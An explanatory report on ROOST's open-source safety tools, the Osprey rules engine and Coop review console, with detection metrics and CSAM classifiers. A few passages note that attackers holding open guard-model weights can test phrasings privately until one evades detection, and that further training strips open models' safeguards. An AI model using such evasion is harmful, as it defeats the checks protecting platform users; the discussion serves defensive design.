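# Open-source safety tools for AI developers and the case for open models

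## Safety tools, open licences and the founding of ROOST

Safety tooling is software that helps an organisation detect, investigate, review and act on harmful content or behaviour from users or AI models. Social networks, games, dating apps, marketplaces and companies that offer chatbots all need it. The people who run it usually call their field trust and safety. Large companies have mostly written their own tools and kept the code private, while smaller ones have rented a service or gone without. ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools), a non-profit that launched in Paris in February 2025, publishes such tools as open source, so anyone may use, study, change and share the code. There is also a wider dispute over whether AI models that anyone can download make AI development safer than models that stay on their developers' servers.

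### One message, four functions

ROOST divides the work of a safety team into detection, investigation, review and enforcement. Suppose a two-hour-old account on a gaming platform sends a fourteen-year-old a picture of a gift card and a link to a page that asks for a parent's bank login. The account sends the same message to sixty other players.

A platform can detect this message in several ways. If it removed the same picture last week, it can recognise the copy by its perceptual hash, a short code that software computes from an image so that near-identical images get near-identical codes. In the moderation process set out by Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, this check happens before publication, and a match stops the item from appearing. A new picture has no match, so the platform also needs a classifier, a model that scores unseen content for how likely it is to break a rule. A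 guard model is a classifier that labels text, images or audio as breaking a safety policy or not. The platform can also check the sender's behaviour with a rules engine, which tests each event on the platform against written rules. One rule might hold any link that an account less than a day old sends to more than twenty strangers. If all these checks miss the message, one of the sixty players may report it.

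To investigate beyond a single message, an analyst searches earlier events for the same link and might find thirty more accounts that have posted it, some of them months old and probably stolen. Rules engines often include a search screen for this work, and Osprey, the engine that Discord gave to ROOST, has one.

Human moderators review flagged items in a console, which queues them and shows each one with its context. Some consoles blur images or turn them grey because a reviewer can often decide without seeing a violent picture in full, according to practitioners consulted for the Atlantic Council's *Building Open Trust and Safety Tools* (2023). ROOST's console is called Coop.

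In the enforcement step, the platform deletes the message, bans the thirty-one accounts and blocks the link. It also adds the picture's hash to its database so that the next copy is blocked at upload. US law also requires providers to report child sexual abuse material (CSAM) to the CyberTipline of the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a clearing house that passes reports to the police.

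The four stages do not always happen in order. A rule can delete a message within a second without a human seeing it, which is why the Atlantic Council classifies rules engines as enforcement tools. Its version of the cycle also has separate stages for measuring results and for explaining decisions to users and regulators.

### The same task at an AI developer

A chatbot company has to do this work for both users' messages and the model's answers. OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals* lists "prompts, completions, uploads" as the material its automated tools check, where completions are the model's answers. The developer can block a harmful prompt and ban the sender, as with the gift-card message. But a harmful answer may follow an innocent question, and banning the person who asked it would not fix the problem. The developer has to stop the answer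 before it reaches the screen, or change the model. One tool for checking answers is a suicide-prevention guardrail that Mila (2026), an AI research institute in Montreal, released with ROOST in July 2026, meant to keep chatbots from encouraging young users to kill themselves.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes all four functions. Classifiers, reasoning models, hash matching and blocklists flag accounts and conversations, and trained staff read the flagged material in context. After this review, a small share is investigated further. The company bans users or, where it sees an imminent and credible risk to others, calls the police. Some risks show only across a long conversation or several conversations, so checking single messages would miss them.

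OpenAI sent NCMEC 126,597 CyberTipline reports between January and June 2026, or about 700 a day, according to its *Trust & transparency* page. The company reports what users ask for as well as what they upload, as its *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* explains. A three-person firm that builds a companion app on a downloaded model also has to handle both requests and uploads, but has nobody to assign to the work. Jernite wrote in *ROOST*, a piece for the model-sharing platform and ROOST partner Hugging Face, that such developers often cannot afford to write safety tools, find that off-the-shelf ones do not fit, and are sometimes refused access to them.

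### Open source, open weights and closed services

What an operator can do with a tool depends on the terms on which it gets it.

| | Inspect | Change | Keep running |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open-source software | All the code | Anything | As long as someone maintains a copy |
| Open-weight model | The parameters and the behaviour, often not the training data or code | The behaviour, by further training | Yes, on the operator's own machines |
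| Closed service | The outputs, and whatever the provider documents | Only the settings on offer | Until the provider stops |

The middle row causes most of the confusion. A model's weights are the numerical parameters that training produces, and many developers publish those and little else. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* requires more. Users must be free to use, study, modify and share the system, and, as BigDATAwire (2024) reported, the developer must supply the complete code for training and running it, along with a full account of how the data was processed and filtered. The Open Source Initiative does not treat the training data as the equivalent of source code. An operator with only the weights can still test a guard model on its own messages, retrain it and freeze a chosen version. But if the model keeps flagging harmless slang from one region, the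 operator may never find out which training examples caused this.

*Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight AI, also points out that published weights cannot be recalled and that further training can remove their built-in safeguards. A platform that depends on a small guard model benefits from the weights being permanent, since no supplier can take the model away. Permanence is a worry if a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, turns out to be dangerous.

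People who rely on a closed service can lose it when its owner shuts it down, as is happening with Perspective API. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, has offered the API free since 2017 to score how toxic a piece of text is, and at its peak it handled 500 million requests a day. Jigsaw told users in *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* that the service will stop on December 31, 2026, and that they will get no direct help moving to a replacement.

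The problems began well before the closure. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) describes how Jigsaw retrained the model without letting users stay on an older version and without a full log of changes. When other researchers rescored a standard set of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way, reducing the number that counted as toxic by 49%. A platform that deleted everything above a fixed score would suddenly have deleted less, with no notice and no way to return to the older version. The service also read only the first 501 characters of each text, a limit missing from its published documentation.

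Hartmann and colleagues argue that researchers should own their measuring tools, and they choose evidence that supports this view, but they also record why so many people used this tool. It was free, responded in a tenth of a second, covered 18 languages and didn't require users to run their own server. It was also better than academic models at finding hate speech in real-world data, though all of them did badly.

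An open tool usually has to be self-hosted, which means the organisation runs the software on its own machines. This keeps sensitive reports and private messages inside the organisation. The licence is free, but the organisation still has to pay staff to run the software and fix problems at any hour, such as a full database. ROOST's *Building Safety Infrastructure in the Open* acknowledges that more capable systems are harder to run and that small teams may have no engineers for the job.

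### Measuring how well a detector works

Take 10,000 messages, of which 100 really break the policy, and a guard model that flags 170 of them. The numbers are invented.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 90 | 9,810 | 9,900 |
| Total | 170 | 9,830 | 10,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged items that break the policy (80 of 170, or 47%). Recall, or the detection rate, is the share of policy-breaking items that the model flags (80 of 100, or 80%). The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags (90 of 9,900, or 0.9%). F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is 0.59 here. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so a model cannot get a high F1 by flagging everything, which gives perfect recall but very low precision,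 or by flagging only one obvious violation.

More than half of the messages that reach the moderators are harmless, even though the false-positive rate is below 1%, because harmless messages outnumber harmful ones by 99 to 1. On a test set that is half harmful and half harmless, the same model's precision rises to about 99%. Precision and F1 depend on the mix of harmful and harmless messages, unlike recall and the false-positive rate. A published F1 is therefore of little use to a platform that doesn't know how common harm was in the test set.

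The test also has to use the platform's own definition of harm. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study that compared Perspective's toxicity scores for tweets by members of the US Congress with human judgements of political incivility, a related but different concept. The best F1 score at any cut-off was 0.33.

### Why small organisations went without

Before 2025 an organisation that needed these tools could build them, rent them or assemble them from free parts.

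Companies usually built their own safety tools. In workshops and interviews for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, about fifty practitioners described companies repeatedly writing custom systems for problems that others had already solved. Platformer's *An overdue idea for making the internet safer* (2025) reported that engineers who changed employers sometimes built the same tool again, then left it half finished when they were given a new assignment. Engine's *Startups, Content Moderation, & Section 230*, a survey with cost figures as of 2021, found that start-ups that had built their own moderation technology had spent between $40,000 and $1 million on it, although the firms in the survey had fewer than ten employees and less than $100,000 in yearly revenue. Mid-sized companies had spent between $500,000 and $30 million. Including staff and software, moderation cost start-ups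 from a few dollars to more than $150 per user, compared with a few cents to a few dollars at the larger firms.

Engine lobbies for start-ups and used these figures to defend a law that shields such firms from lawsuits over what their users post. It does not say how many firms it asked, so the figures are better read as examples than as averages. Most of the start-ups used no moderation technology, partly because they were still too small to need it.

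Renting was cheaper at the start. The same start-ups paid up to $10,000 a year for a licence and up to $10,000 once to connect it to their service. But the supplier could stop providing the service. In 2018 Twitter bought Smyte, a start-up that scanned content for other companies, and cut off Smyte's customers 30 minutes after announcing the deal, according to Platformer. Discord, a chat platform popular with gamers, was one of those customers and had to build a replacement from scratch. The Atlantic Council's first estimate was that other companies had bought as many as a third of all trust and safety start-ups in the previous decade.

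Free code for detection was plentiful, and a quick search of the code-hosting site GitHub turned up more than 500 libraries for classifying content. But no one kept a trusted list of them or compared how well they worked, and users had to adapt each one heavily. Practitioners also feared relying on a project whose owner might abandon it, since people who post harmful content keep changing their methods and a neglected tool soon stops catching them. The Atlantic Council found few open tools for review and enforcement. Discord was willing to publish its rules engine, but wanted someone else to take over its maintenance first. The problem was largely a lack of maintenance, and the Atlantic Council proposed a single institution to maintain the tools that companies were ready to donate.

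### The launch in Paris

That proposal led fairly directly to ROOST. In February 2024 Columbia University set up a Trust and Safety Tooling Consortium to survey existing open tools. Columbia's Institute of Global Politics (2024), which housed the consortium, traced the idea to the Atlantic Council's task force. Camille François, the consortium's co-founder, had been a member of that task force. Google and Discord were already among the consortium's donors.

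A year later the consortium became an independent non-profit with François as president, and on February 10, 2025 it launched at the AI Action Summit, a meeting of governments and companies in Paris. ROOST's *Leading Technology Companies and Foundations Back New Initiative* (2025) named nine founding partners. They were four companies (Discord, Google, OpenAI and the gaming platform Roblox), four philanthropic bodies (the Knight Foundation, AI Collaborative, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation and the Project Liberty Institute) and Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. More than a dozen organisations joined as launch partners, including Microsoft, Mozilla, Wikimedia and the social network Bluesky. Bluesky's staff said that matching the safety measures of established platforms takes "hundreds of tools and millions of dollars". Platformer noted that Meta, Reddit and Snap had not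 joined.

Reports of ROOST's initial funding differ slightly. Its press release said it had raised "more than $27 million" for its first four years, which news reports shortened to $27 million. *Launching ROOST*, François's letter of thanks to the partners, gave $28 million. About three months later, ROOST put its initial support at $28.5 million "in funding and in-kind contributions". That figure is the most exact and the best one to use, though it includes goods or services as well as cash. It averages about $7 million a year over four years. One company in Engine's survey had spent more than the full $28.5 million on its own moderation tools.

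### What ROOST builds and what it leaves out

ROOST's *Safety for Everyone* matches the three parts of ROOST's stack to the functions of a safety team: Osprey for rules and investigation, Coop for review, and the ROOST Model Community, a collection of open safety models, for detection. Discord donated Osprey, and ROOST bought the technology behind Coop from a company called Cove. ROOST also helps to maintain Hasher-Matcher-Actioner, a free hash-matching system from Meta, although Meta did not take part in ROOST's launch.

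ROOST supplies no sample policy on hate speech or nudity, so even a platform that installs all its tools must decide what to forbid. *ROOST Reminds Us Why Open Source Tools Matter* (Khan, 2025) lists this as an obstacle to adoption, along with the risk that the smallest organisations would lack the skill to adapt the tools. It would be odd, though, for an organisation partly funded by Google and OpenAI to write speech rules for their smaller competitors, and a dating app and an encyclopedia need different rules.

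In its roadmap for the second half of 2026, ROOST puts reliability and easier installation ahead of new features. It leaves age verification and identity checks to the specialised teams already working on them. Its tools are for staff at organisations that host content, so it does not make tools for the public to use directly, such as report buttons or personal filters. It works with partners to develop new detection methods, including ways to find abuse images that are not yet in any database. As AI features arrive, ROOST promises to keep versions without them available for teams that prefer to work without AI, but how long it supports those versions depends on each project's policy.

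## Osprey, the rules engine that Discord opened and Bluesky adopted

Osprey is probably the replacement that Discord wrote after losing Smyte, since a diagram in Discord's engineering post still has the label "Smite/Osprey". ROOST announced an open version in July 2025 and released the first code in October. Discord now runs the open version, and Bluesky has replaced its own rules engine with it.

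### One login attempt, step by step

*Osprey*, Miller and Ayu's Discord post, explains the engine using the example of a login attempt by an account named Daffy Duck. The platform's login service sends Osprey a short structured record of the attempt, containing the type of event and the account's ID number, username, email address and IP address (which identifies the internet connection). This record is called an action. Each platform chooses what its actions contain, so one that doesn't want IP addresses in its safety tools can leave them out.

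The login service can continue its own work after putting the action in a message queue, which stores events until a machine is available to process them. It can also call Osprey directly and wait for the result. Waiting makes sense here because the service needs the result before it can admit or reject the user.

A program called a rules worker then runs the action through the platform's rules. Safety staff write these in SML, short for "Some Made-up Language", which Discord based on Python so that people with little technical knowledge could use it. The rule in the example copies the account's ID and email address out of the action and checks whether the address matches a known spammer's. If it does, a second block labels the account "spammer" and returns the verdict "reject". The login service, rather than Osprey, reads the verdict and turns the user away.

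The ID and the email address are features, which are named values that rules can use and analysts can search later. The ID is also an entity, which is a feature that represents something lasting, such as a user or a server, and can carry labels. Adding a label is one kind of effect, and Osprey applies all effects together after the rules have run. The label stays on the account after the verdict stops that one login, so another rule can act on it next week even if the spammer has changed email address. According to ROOST's *Osprey* README, operators have to supply the service that stores these labels, though ROOST provides an example built on Postgres, a free database.

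When a check needs more than a comparison of two values, an engineer writes a user-defined function in ordinary Python, and rule writers call it by name. Miller and Ayu show one that sends a link to a separate spam model and gets back a score between 0 and 1. A guard model can be called the same way. The developer guide for AT Protocol, the open standard Bluesky runs on, mentions language models and other classifiers as sources of such signals.

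When the worker finishes, it passes the results to output sinks, pieces of code that store them or send them on. One standard sink feeds a database called Druid, which supplies the data for the investigation screen. An analyst can use the screen to find every event with the spammer's email address, chart the events by the minute, list the most common IP addresses and open an account's full history. If a pattern emerges, the analyst turns it into a rule. Discord can send new rules to its workers without reinstalling the software, so a rule can take effect within minutes. The screen also gives staff a detailed view of people's private activity, and Discord logs staff access and limits who can open which records.

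### What Discord's load amounts to

As of December 2025, Discord ran about 400 million actions a day, of 204 types, through the open-source version of Osprey. It had 2,288 rules and 99 functions of its own. Miller and Ayu write that the average action triggers about 500 rules, but they must mean that Osprey evaluates that many, because they also describe most of the events as benign.

A load of 400 million actions a day averages about 4,600 a second. At 500 rules each, that is 200 billion rule evaluations a day, or 2.3 million a second. InfoQ's *Discord Open Sources Osprey Safety Rules Engine* (2026) gives the per-second figure. Real traffic comes in bursts, which platforms can handle by adding workers. An optional coordinator divides the work between events that need an immediate answer and events that can wait.

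These numbers show that Osprey can almost certainly handle a very large platform, but Miller and Ayu don't report how many machines Discord uses to run it or how long a user waits for a verdict. A smaller adopter may care more that Discord depends on the same code and would harm itself by abandoning it.

### Bluesky's move from AutoMod

Bluesky grew from about 15 million users in November 2024 to about 39 million in September 2025. Changing the rules in its own rules engine, AutoMod, was slow. According to Bluesky's *HOWTO* for rule writers, they had to write each rule as a function in the programming language Go, register it with the engine, test it and deploy it, at first with reduced effects. The analysts who spotted new kinds of spam were not Go programmers, so they had to wait for an engineer.

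AutoMod also had no screen for investigations. Analysts used other companies' products, which let them search only preset fields. Chang's February 2026 ROOST case study, *How Bluesky Transformed their Safety Operations with Osprey*, gives the example of a suspicious IP address. In Osprey, an analyst can type in the address to search for it. With the earlier products, the analyst had to choose a type of event, filter for the suspicious behaviour and read the addresses off the results.

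To connect Osprey, Bluesky's engineers fed it the "firehose", the network's live stream of events, and wrote functions for Bluesky's own moderation actions. They then built a sink to send out the results and a receiver to apply them in Ozone, Bluesky's review console. A platform without a console might eventually use ROOST's Coop here. One of the first rules, about 20 lines long, targets accounts that sell T-shirts through spam. It labels an account as a spammer if the account is new, comes from a country on a high-risk list and uses a known spam domain.

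Chang reports that Osprey handles more than 45 million events a day at Bluesky, with peaks above 5,900 a second, about eleven times the average of roughly 520. ROOST staff said at FOSDEM, an open-source conference in Brussels, that Discord's volume was "orders of magnitude" larger, but Discord's 400 million events are only about nine times Bluesky's 45 million.

The events lead to more than 100,000 enforcement actions a day, or about one for every 450 events. Bluesky's team produced 22 new rules a month, up from 13. By early estimates, data storage costs fell by about 70%, or $70,000 a year. If both figures are for the same bill, it fell from about $100,000 a year to $30,000.

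All these figures come from ROOST and Bluesky, which both have an interest in Osprey looking good, and there was no control group. Bluesky also changed a lot else at about the same time. Its transparency report for 2025 describes adding staff to work on bots and spam in May, hiring an analyst to investigate influence operations and introducing a new penalty system in November (Bluesky, 2026). The extra analyst could account for some of the extra rules. The count may also include old rules that engineers copied over from AutoMod, because one of them told Chang that moving the existing rules had taken almost no work. The increase from 13 rules to 22 would also not be an improvement if the rules were careless.

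The figure of 100,000 actions a day is hard to reconcile with Bluesky's own totals. Bluesky counted 16.49 million labels and 2.45 million takedowns in 2025, or about 52,000 a day together. Most of the labels marked adult or suggestive images and came from a scanner run by another company, Hive. Either Osprey's volume rose steeply around the end of the year, or ROOST's definition of enforcement includes actions that Bluesky's report leaves out. Chang also gives no error rate, so the case study doesn't establish how many of the 100,000 actions were correct. Finding out would take an independent test of Bluesky's moderation.

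The storage saving is easier to believe, since Bluesky could see it in its bills. But the figure excludes the engineers' time and the cost of running Osprey's other parts. I therefore take the case as good evidence that Osprey runs reliably on a network of 40 million users and that analysts like it, but weak evidence that it catches more abuse.

### Does open code help abusers?

Safety teams have traditionally kept their methods secret, because an abuser who knows how a filter works can get around it. The Atlantic Council (2023) advised services to consider how much public access to a tool's inner workings would help people evade it. When OpenAI released open-weight safety classifiers in 2025, some experts told Fortune (2025) that business customers might get a false sense of security, since attackers could study the models for weak spots.

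Osprey is a useful test of this objection because Discord published only part of its system. Anyone can read how a worker evaluates a rule, but Discord withheld its full set of rules, most of its functions, some of its output sinks and its counter service, which is closely tied to its internal databases.

Suppose the gift-card scammer on the gaming platform reads all of Osprey's public code. The scammer learns that a platform can check an account's age and label the account, which is no surprise. Each platform keeps its own rules private, so the code doesn't reveal that this platform holds any link that an account less than a day old sends to more than twenty strangers. Someone who knew that rule would wait a day or stop at twenty.

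Bluesky made the same distinction before it adopted Osprey. AutoMod's code was public, but Bluesky's *hepa* (2025) README explains that the company ran a private version "to protect methods and mechanisms". ROOST's staff were more dismissive of secrecy in their FOSDEM talk, *Stop reinventing in isolation*, saying that security through obscurity is "not really a valid thing". That is reasonable for the engine but too strong for the rules. Cryptographers can publish a cipher because nobody can guess the key, but a scammer with spare accounts can find a limit of twenty recipients by trying ten, then twenty, then thirty. Keeping the limit secret still gives the platform some time, and being able to change a rule within minutes gives it more.

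Some operators do publish rules. Chang's case study reproduced the T-shirt rule while Bluesky was still using it. In *Osprey ATProto Ruleset*, a developer known as hailey.at released all the rules behind a personal labelling service for Bluesky posts. A comparison of how quickly spammers get around public and private rules would be the best evidence on this question, but neither Chang nor hailey.at offers one.

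Attackers can search public code for bugs, such as a rule that crashes on a malformed message it should have matched. Outsiders can also find and fix those bugs, and a later release of Osprey added text and number functions that handle malformed input. Staff who discuss problems in public could also reveal which attacks their employer is struggling with. ROOST's *Open by Design* explains that contributors can use pseudonyms and keep their employer's name private.

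The objection is stronger against guard models, which Fortune's experts were worried about. A classifier's detection logic is in its weights, so an attacker who downloads them can try thousands of phrasings in private and send only one that passes. An attacker who has Osprey's code but not a platform's rules can't test messages this way.

Adopters have extra work to do because Discord held back some parts of Osprey. The rule about twenty strangers, for example, needs a counter to count recipients across separate messages. Hailey.at had to add one to a modified copy of Osprey, along with a sink for Bluesky's labels and a way to call machine-learning models. Discord has said it plans to help build open counter and label plug-ins.

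### Versions 1.0 and 1.1

ROOST released Osprey 1.0 around February 1, 2026, under the open-source Apache 2 licence. ROOST's *Introducing Osprey V1.0* presents it as the first stable release, after contributors from several organisations had worked on Discord's code. Five Discord engineers had done much of the preparation earlier, spending months replacing internal parts with ones that outsiders could use. According to a post by ROOST's head of product on the forum Hacker News, the release included the rules engine, the investigation screen, a labelling service and the coordinator.

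Version 1.1.0 followed later in 2026 and mostly improved daily use. In ROOST's announcement, *Osprey 1.1.0*, Shen acknowledges that investigators previously had to read the source code to learn which rules their installation contained. A new page lists every rule with its description and the signals it uses, and flags rules that refer to something a colleague has deleted. A second page lists the available features. Engineers got a standard load test and a measure of the delay between an event arriving and a rule firing. An increase in this delay is often the earliest sign that Osprey is falling behind.

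The release also includes an experimental function that checks whether a user belongs to a named group. A platform can use it to enforce a rule against one group and not another, then compare the two. If users were assigned to groups at random, this would give Bluesky the control group that its case study lacks. Such a comparison would suit spam better than dangerous content, which few platforms would want to leave half their users exposed to.

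ROOST's accounts differ on how easy SML is to learn. Chang writes that it has an easy learning curve and that colleagues who have never programmed can follow the T-shirt rule. Shen writes that new teams face a learning curve, and ROOST is working on a way to query Osprey in plain language through an outside language model. These accounts can both be true, because reading a finished rule is much easier than writing one. Analysts still depend on an engineering process to make a rule live. ROOST plans to let them draft rules on the screen, but a draft will not take effect until someone merges it into the code and the engine reloads.

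### Who can run it

ROOST's *Osprey* product page recommends the engine for "platforms of all sizes". Osprey is easy to try because the demonstration runs on a laptop. But the standard installation in ROOST's *Setup Guide* starts a worker, the investigation screen and a separate program that serves its data, the Kafka message queue, and the Postgres and Druid databases. Before live use, engineers have to connect the platform's own events and enforcement actions, as Bluesky's did, and someone then has to keep all of these components running.

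An audience member at FOSDEM asked whether Osprey was worth using for a smaller number of events. ROOST's staff answered that it could overwhelm a small team with no experience of data analysis, and that it often feels like overkill until a platform suffers its first big attack. This is better guidance than the product page gives, but a team in the middle of an attack has no time to install six services and learn a query language.

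Small operators can run Osprey without the coordinator or the investigation screen, and can load its rules from ordinary files. Those who leave out the screen don't need Druid either, but they lose the searches that Bluesky's analysts found useful.

A company that already runs a message queue, has an engineer on call and employs someone to write rules every week should be able to run Osprey. A forum with volunteer moderators and a few thousand posts a day would probably get more good from a word filter and a daily database search, with less work. For companies in between, the engineer's salary may matter more than the storage savings, because a few months of one engineer's time could cost more than the $70,000 that Bluesky expects to save in a year.

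The README names only three adopters: Discord, Bluesky and the Matrix.org Foundation. The foundation, which looks after an open messaging network, was still testing Osprey in February 2026. None of the three is primarily an AI developer. A chatbot company could send prompts and answers to Osprey as actions, but it would have to write the connections and rules itself. ROOST's list of community projects shows some signs of smaller-scale use. Skywatch.blue, an independent labelling service for Bluesky and related apps, runs on Osprey, and the developer of an experimental project called fruitfly has rebuilt the idea as a single self-contained program.

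## Coop, a free review console with child-abuse reporting

Osprey's rules can hold a suspicious picture, but someone usually has to look at it before the platform bans the sender or reports a crime. Moderators do this in Coop, ROOST's review console. The two programs still run separately, but ROOST plans to let reviewers in Coop see what Osprey has flagged and to feed their decisions back into Osprey.

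### From Cove to Coop

Coop began as Cove, a moderation service that a start-up ran for companies such as Notion, which makes software for notes and documents. ROOST bought the technology in July 2025 with money from philanthropic donors. According to ROOST's *Coop is now a Digital Public Good* (2026), this was probably the first time an independent non-profit had bought a start-up's technology to give it away. Notion kept using Cove's code after it was renamed Coop, whereas Smyte's customers lost their tool when Twitter bought Smyte.

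Nobody outside the start-up could have run that code without changes, because it depended on Amazon's cloud, could send statistics only to Snowflake, a commercial data warehouse, and had little documentation. ROOST's *Meet Coop V.0* describes how engineers spent several months rebuilding it. They replaced the Amazon services with packages that run on any server, added free alternatives to Snowflake, changed the data model to suit a single organisation, and wrote guides for newcomers. ROOST released version 0 in February 2026 and version 1.0 in June.

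Early versions of Coop needed about 20 gigabytes of memory, which is a lot for a two-person start-up to rent. Version 1.0 needs about eight. Alex Garnett, who writes developer documentation at Bluesky, installed it and estimated in *Policy Without Tools Is Just Poetry*, an Off Protocol podcast interview with ROOST's Juliet Shen, that a suitable server costs about $10 a month. Garnett also found that Coop's documentation explains how it receives content, but that it had no ready-made connection to bring content in from a platform, so each adopter's engineers had to write one. Shen agreed that this was the last missing piece of the deployment guide.

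### One image, from upload to report

Suppose someone uploads a newly made abuse image to a small chat app. The app sends Coop the image, the uploader's account number and any context its engineers chose to include. New uploads go to automated checks, while user complaints go straight to human review.

The first check compares the image with known CSAM through Meta's Hasher-Matcher-Actioner. This image is new, so nothing matches. Coop then passes it to a classifier, such as Google's Content Safety API, which returns a score for how urgently someone should review it. If the app uses OpenAI's classifier, the operator has to stop any image that matches a hash before it reaches the classifier, because OpenAI forbids developers to submit known CSAM.

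The operator's rules determine what happens next. A rule might immediately hide an image with a high score and put it at the top of a queue for specially trained reviewers. Coop can also score text, which is useful because grooming messages often come before images.

Coop shows reviewers each image blurred and in greyscale, with a slider to reduce the blur. Videos start muted. The organisation sets these protections, and reviewers can adjust their own settings. Next to the image are the classifier's score, the rule that sent the image to the queue, the uploader's history and any related reports. Shen also wants to add a short Tetris-style game, since there is evidence that such games reduce the mental strain of this work.

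The reviewer chooses from the actions that the platform's policy allows, and an administrator can require a stated reason for each decision. Coop records the decision and sends it to the chat app. As with Osprey, the platform's own software then carries out the penalty, in this case by deleting the image and banning the account.

The reviewer can then file a report to NCMEC's CyberTipline without leaving Coop, if the company has registered with NCMEC. Since version 1.0, these reports automatically include the IP address, according to ROOST's *Coop 1.0*. An address can show which country's police should get the case and help them identify the suspect. Companies outside the United States may need to report to a local hotline instead. In February, ROOST listed support for INHOPE's common set of labels for categorising abuse material as future work. INHOPE is the international association of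 hotlines.

### Why the hash check missed the image

A toy version of perceptual hashing shrinks each picture to a four-by-four grid of grey squares. It writes 1 for each square brighter than the picture's average and 0 for each darker one, which gives a 16-bit code. In this version, two pictures match if their codes differ in three bits or fewer.

| Picture | Code | Bits that differ from the known image |
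| --- | --- | --- |
| Known image, on the list | 1100 1110 0011 0001 | 0 |
| Smaller, compressed copy | 1100 1010 0011 0011 | 2, so a match |
| New image | 0110 0101 1010 1100 | 10, so no match |

Shrinking or compressing a picture changes its pattern of light and dark only a little, so the copy stays under the threshold. The new image may show equally serious abuse, but the code contains no information about what a picture shows.

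Raising the threshold to ten would catch the new image, but only by chance. If the bits behaved like coin tosses, about 90% of pairs of unrelated pictures would differ in ten bits or fewer, so the software would flag nearly everything. Even at a threshold of three, about 1% of unrelated pictures would match any given entry on the list. Real systems avoid this by using longer codes, such as the 256-bit codes that Meta's PDQ produces.

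An operator needs a list of known hashes as well as the matching software, as OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* explains. NCMEC supplies such lists, and the Internet Watch Foundation, a British hotline, runs a matching service for eligible small businesses. A picture gets onto a list only after someone has found it and confirmed what it shows, so matching misses every copy until then. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) names sextortion (blackmail with sexual images) and AI image generators as major sources of new material.

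### OpenAI's classifier for new images

OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announced an image classifier for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) on November 16, 2026, and Coop supported it from the first day. The classifier judges an image by its visual features and returns risk scores. Kumari's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings* reports that it is the first widely available CSAM classifier with a separate signal for images that may be AI-generated.

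OpenAI estimated from user uploads that the classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool and find about as many abusive ones. If the existing tool flagged 1,000 images and 100 were abusive, reviewers using the new one would check 520 images to find about the same number. The share of flagged images that are abusive would rise from 10% to about 19%, which fits OpenAI's statement that a flagged image is about twice as likely to show abuse.

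Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports results from three early partners. Reviewers at fal, which hosts image-generating models, confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as new CSAM. SafetyKit found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving sexualised drawings or animations of children. At invideo AI, one flagged case in four led to a ban. These numbers aren't comparable, because the first is precision, the second is recall for one kind of image, and the third depends partly on when invideo AI chooses to ban people.

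More worryingly, the classifier's main signal detected 61.3% of abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with between 84.5% and 90.3% for the other racial groups in the test. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) reports these figures from the model card, in which OpenAI describes the classifier's training and performance. At these rates, the signal would miss 387 of every 1,000 abuse images of Black children, and between 97 and 155 of every 1,000 for the other groups.

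The classifier is also weaker on images of the youngest children, and OpenAI has not tested it on video. Two of the article's five authors work at ROOST, which OpenAI helps to fund, which is a reason to discount their praise for OpenAI's openness somewhat. But they do highlight the card's worst number, and they note that other providers publish no such cards, so nobody can tell whether competing classifiers have the same gap.

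### Free, but only with permission

OpenAI charges nothing for the classifier, but organisations must apply for access and show that they can review flagged images and report abuse to NCMEC. John Buckley, who leads OpenAI's public policy on child safety, said the company would not give the classifier to individual developers without training in reviewing this material, according to UA.News' *OpenAI unveils tool to detect child sexual abuse material*.

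Requiring human review makes sense because abuse images are rare on most services, so most flags can be wrong even when the false-positive rate is low. If a classifier wrongly flagged 0.1% of a million harmless pictures, a developer who banned or reported every flagged user would accuse up to a thousand innocent people, probably including some parents who had uploaded holiday photographs.

Approved users reach the classifier through OpenAI's servers and do not get its weights, for good reason. Anyone who had the weights could test images in private until one escaped detection, a problem open guard models also have. They could also use the classifier to search for abuse images instead of blocking them.

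Open weights would also bring fewer benefits here than usual, because few outsiders could lawfully retrain or test the model. Possessing CSAM is a crime in most countries, and OpenAI could train and test its model only because NCMEC gave it controlled access to material from past cases.

A downloadable CSAM classifier would still let operators keep private pictures on their own machines. Coop can do that for hash matching, since Hasher-Matcher-Actioner runs beside it on the operator's server, but to use the classifiers from Google and OpenAI, the operator has to send each picture to another company. The danger of giving abusers a private testing tool probably outweighs this privacy benefit, which would be a strong argument for releasing the weights of most other tools.

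A developer can therefore install Coop's open code without asking anyone, but still needs permission for the hash lists, classifiers and reporting account that make it useful against CSAM. The owner of a classifier can also change or withdraw it, as Jigsaw did with Perspective. Coop reduces this risk a little because an operator can switch classifiers and keep the same queues and records.

ROOST also puts pressure on closed suppliers through Coop, which displays a model card for every outside tool it connects to and leaves the fields blank if the supplier has published nothing. Publishing error rates matters more for a CSAM classifier than for most software, because customers can't easily measure the rates themselves.

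### What adopters report

Many companies that could use Coop have little or nothing in place, and some handle reviews in spreadsheets. According to ROOST, a few large firms send most of the reports that child-safety hotlines receive, while thousands of registered providers report too little or nothing.

The best-known small adopter is Kyodo, a messaging platform whose users have sent more than 150 million messages. Its chief executive told ROOST that Coop had "totally transformed how we protect people", and ROOST reports that Kyodo now catches threats it used to miss. Shen said it costs less than $200 a month to run.

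Neither ROOST nor Kyodo has published how many threats the company caught before and after the change, or how many flags were wrong. If Kyodo had no image detection before Coop, almost any detector would have found more. The $200 presumably covers servers but not the people who review the images.

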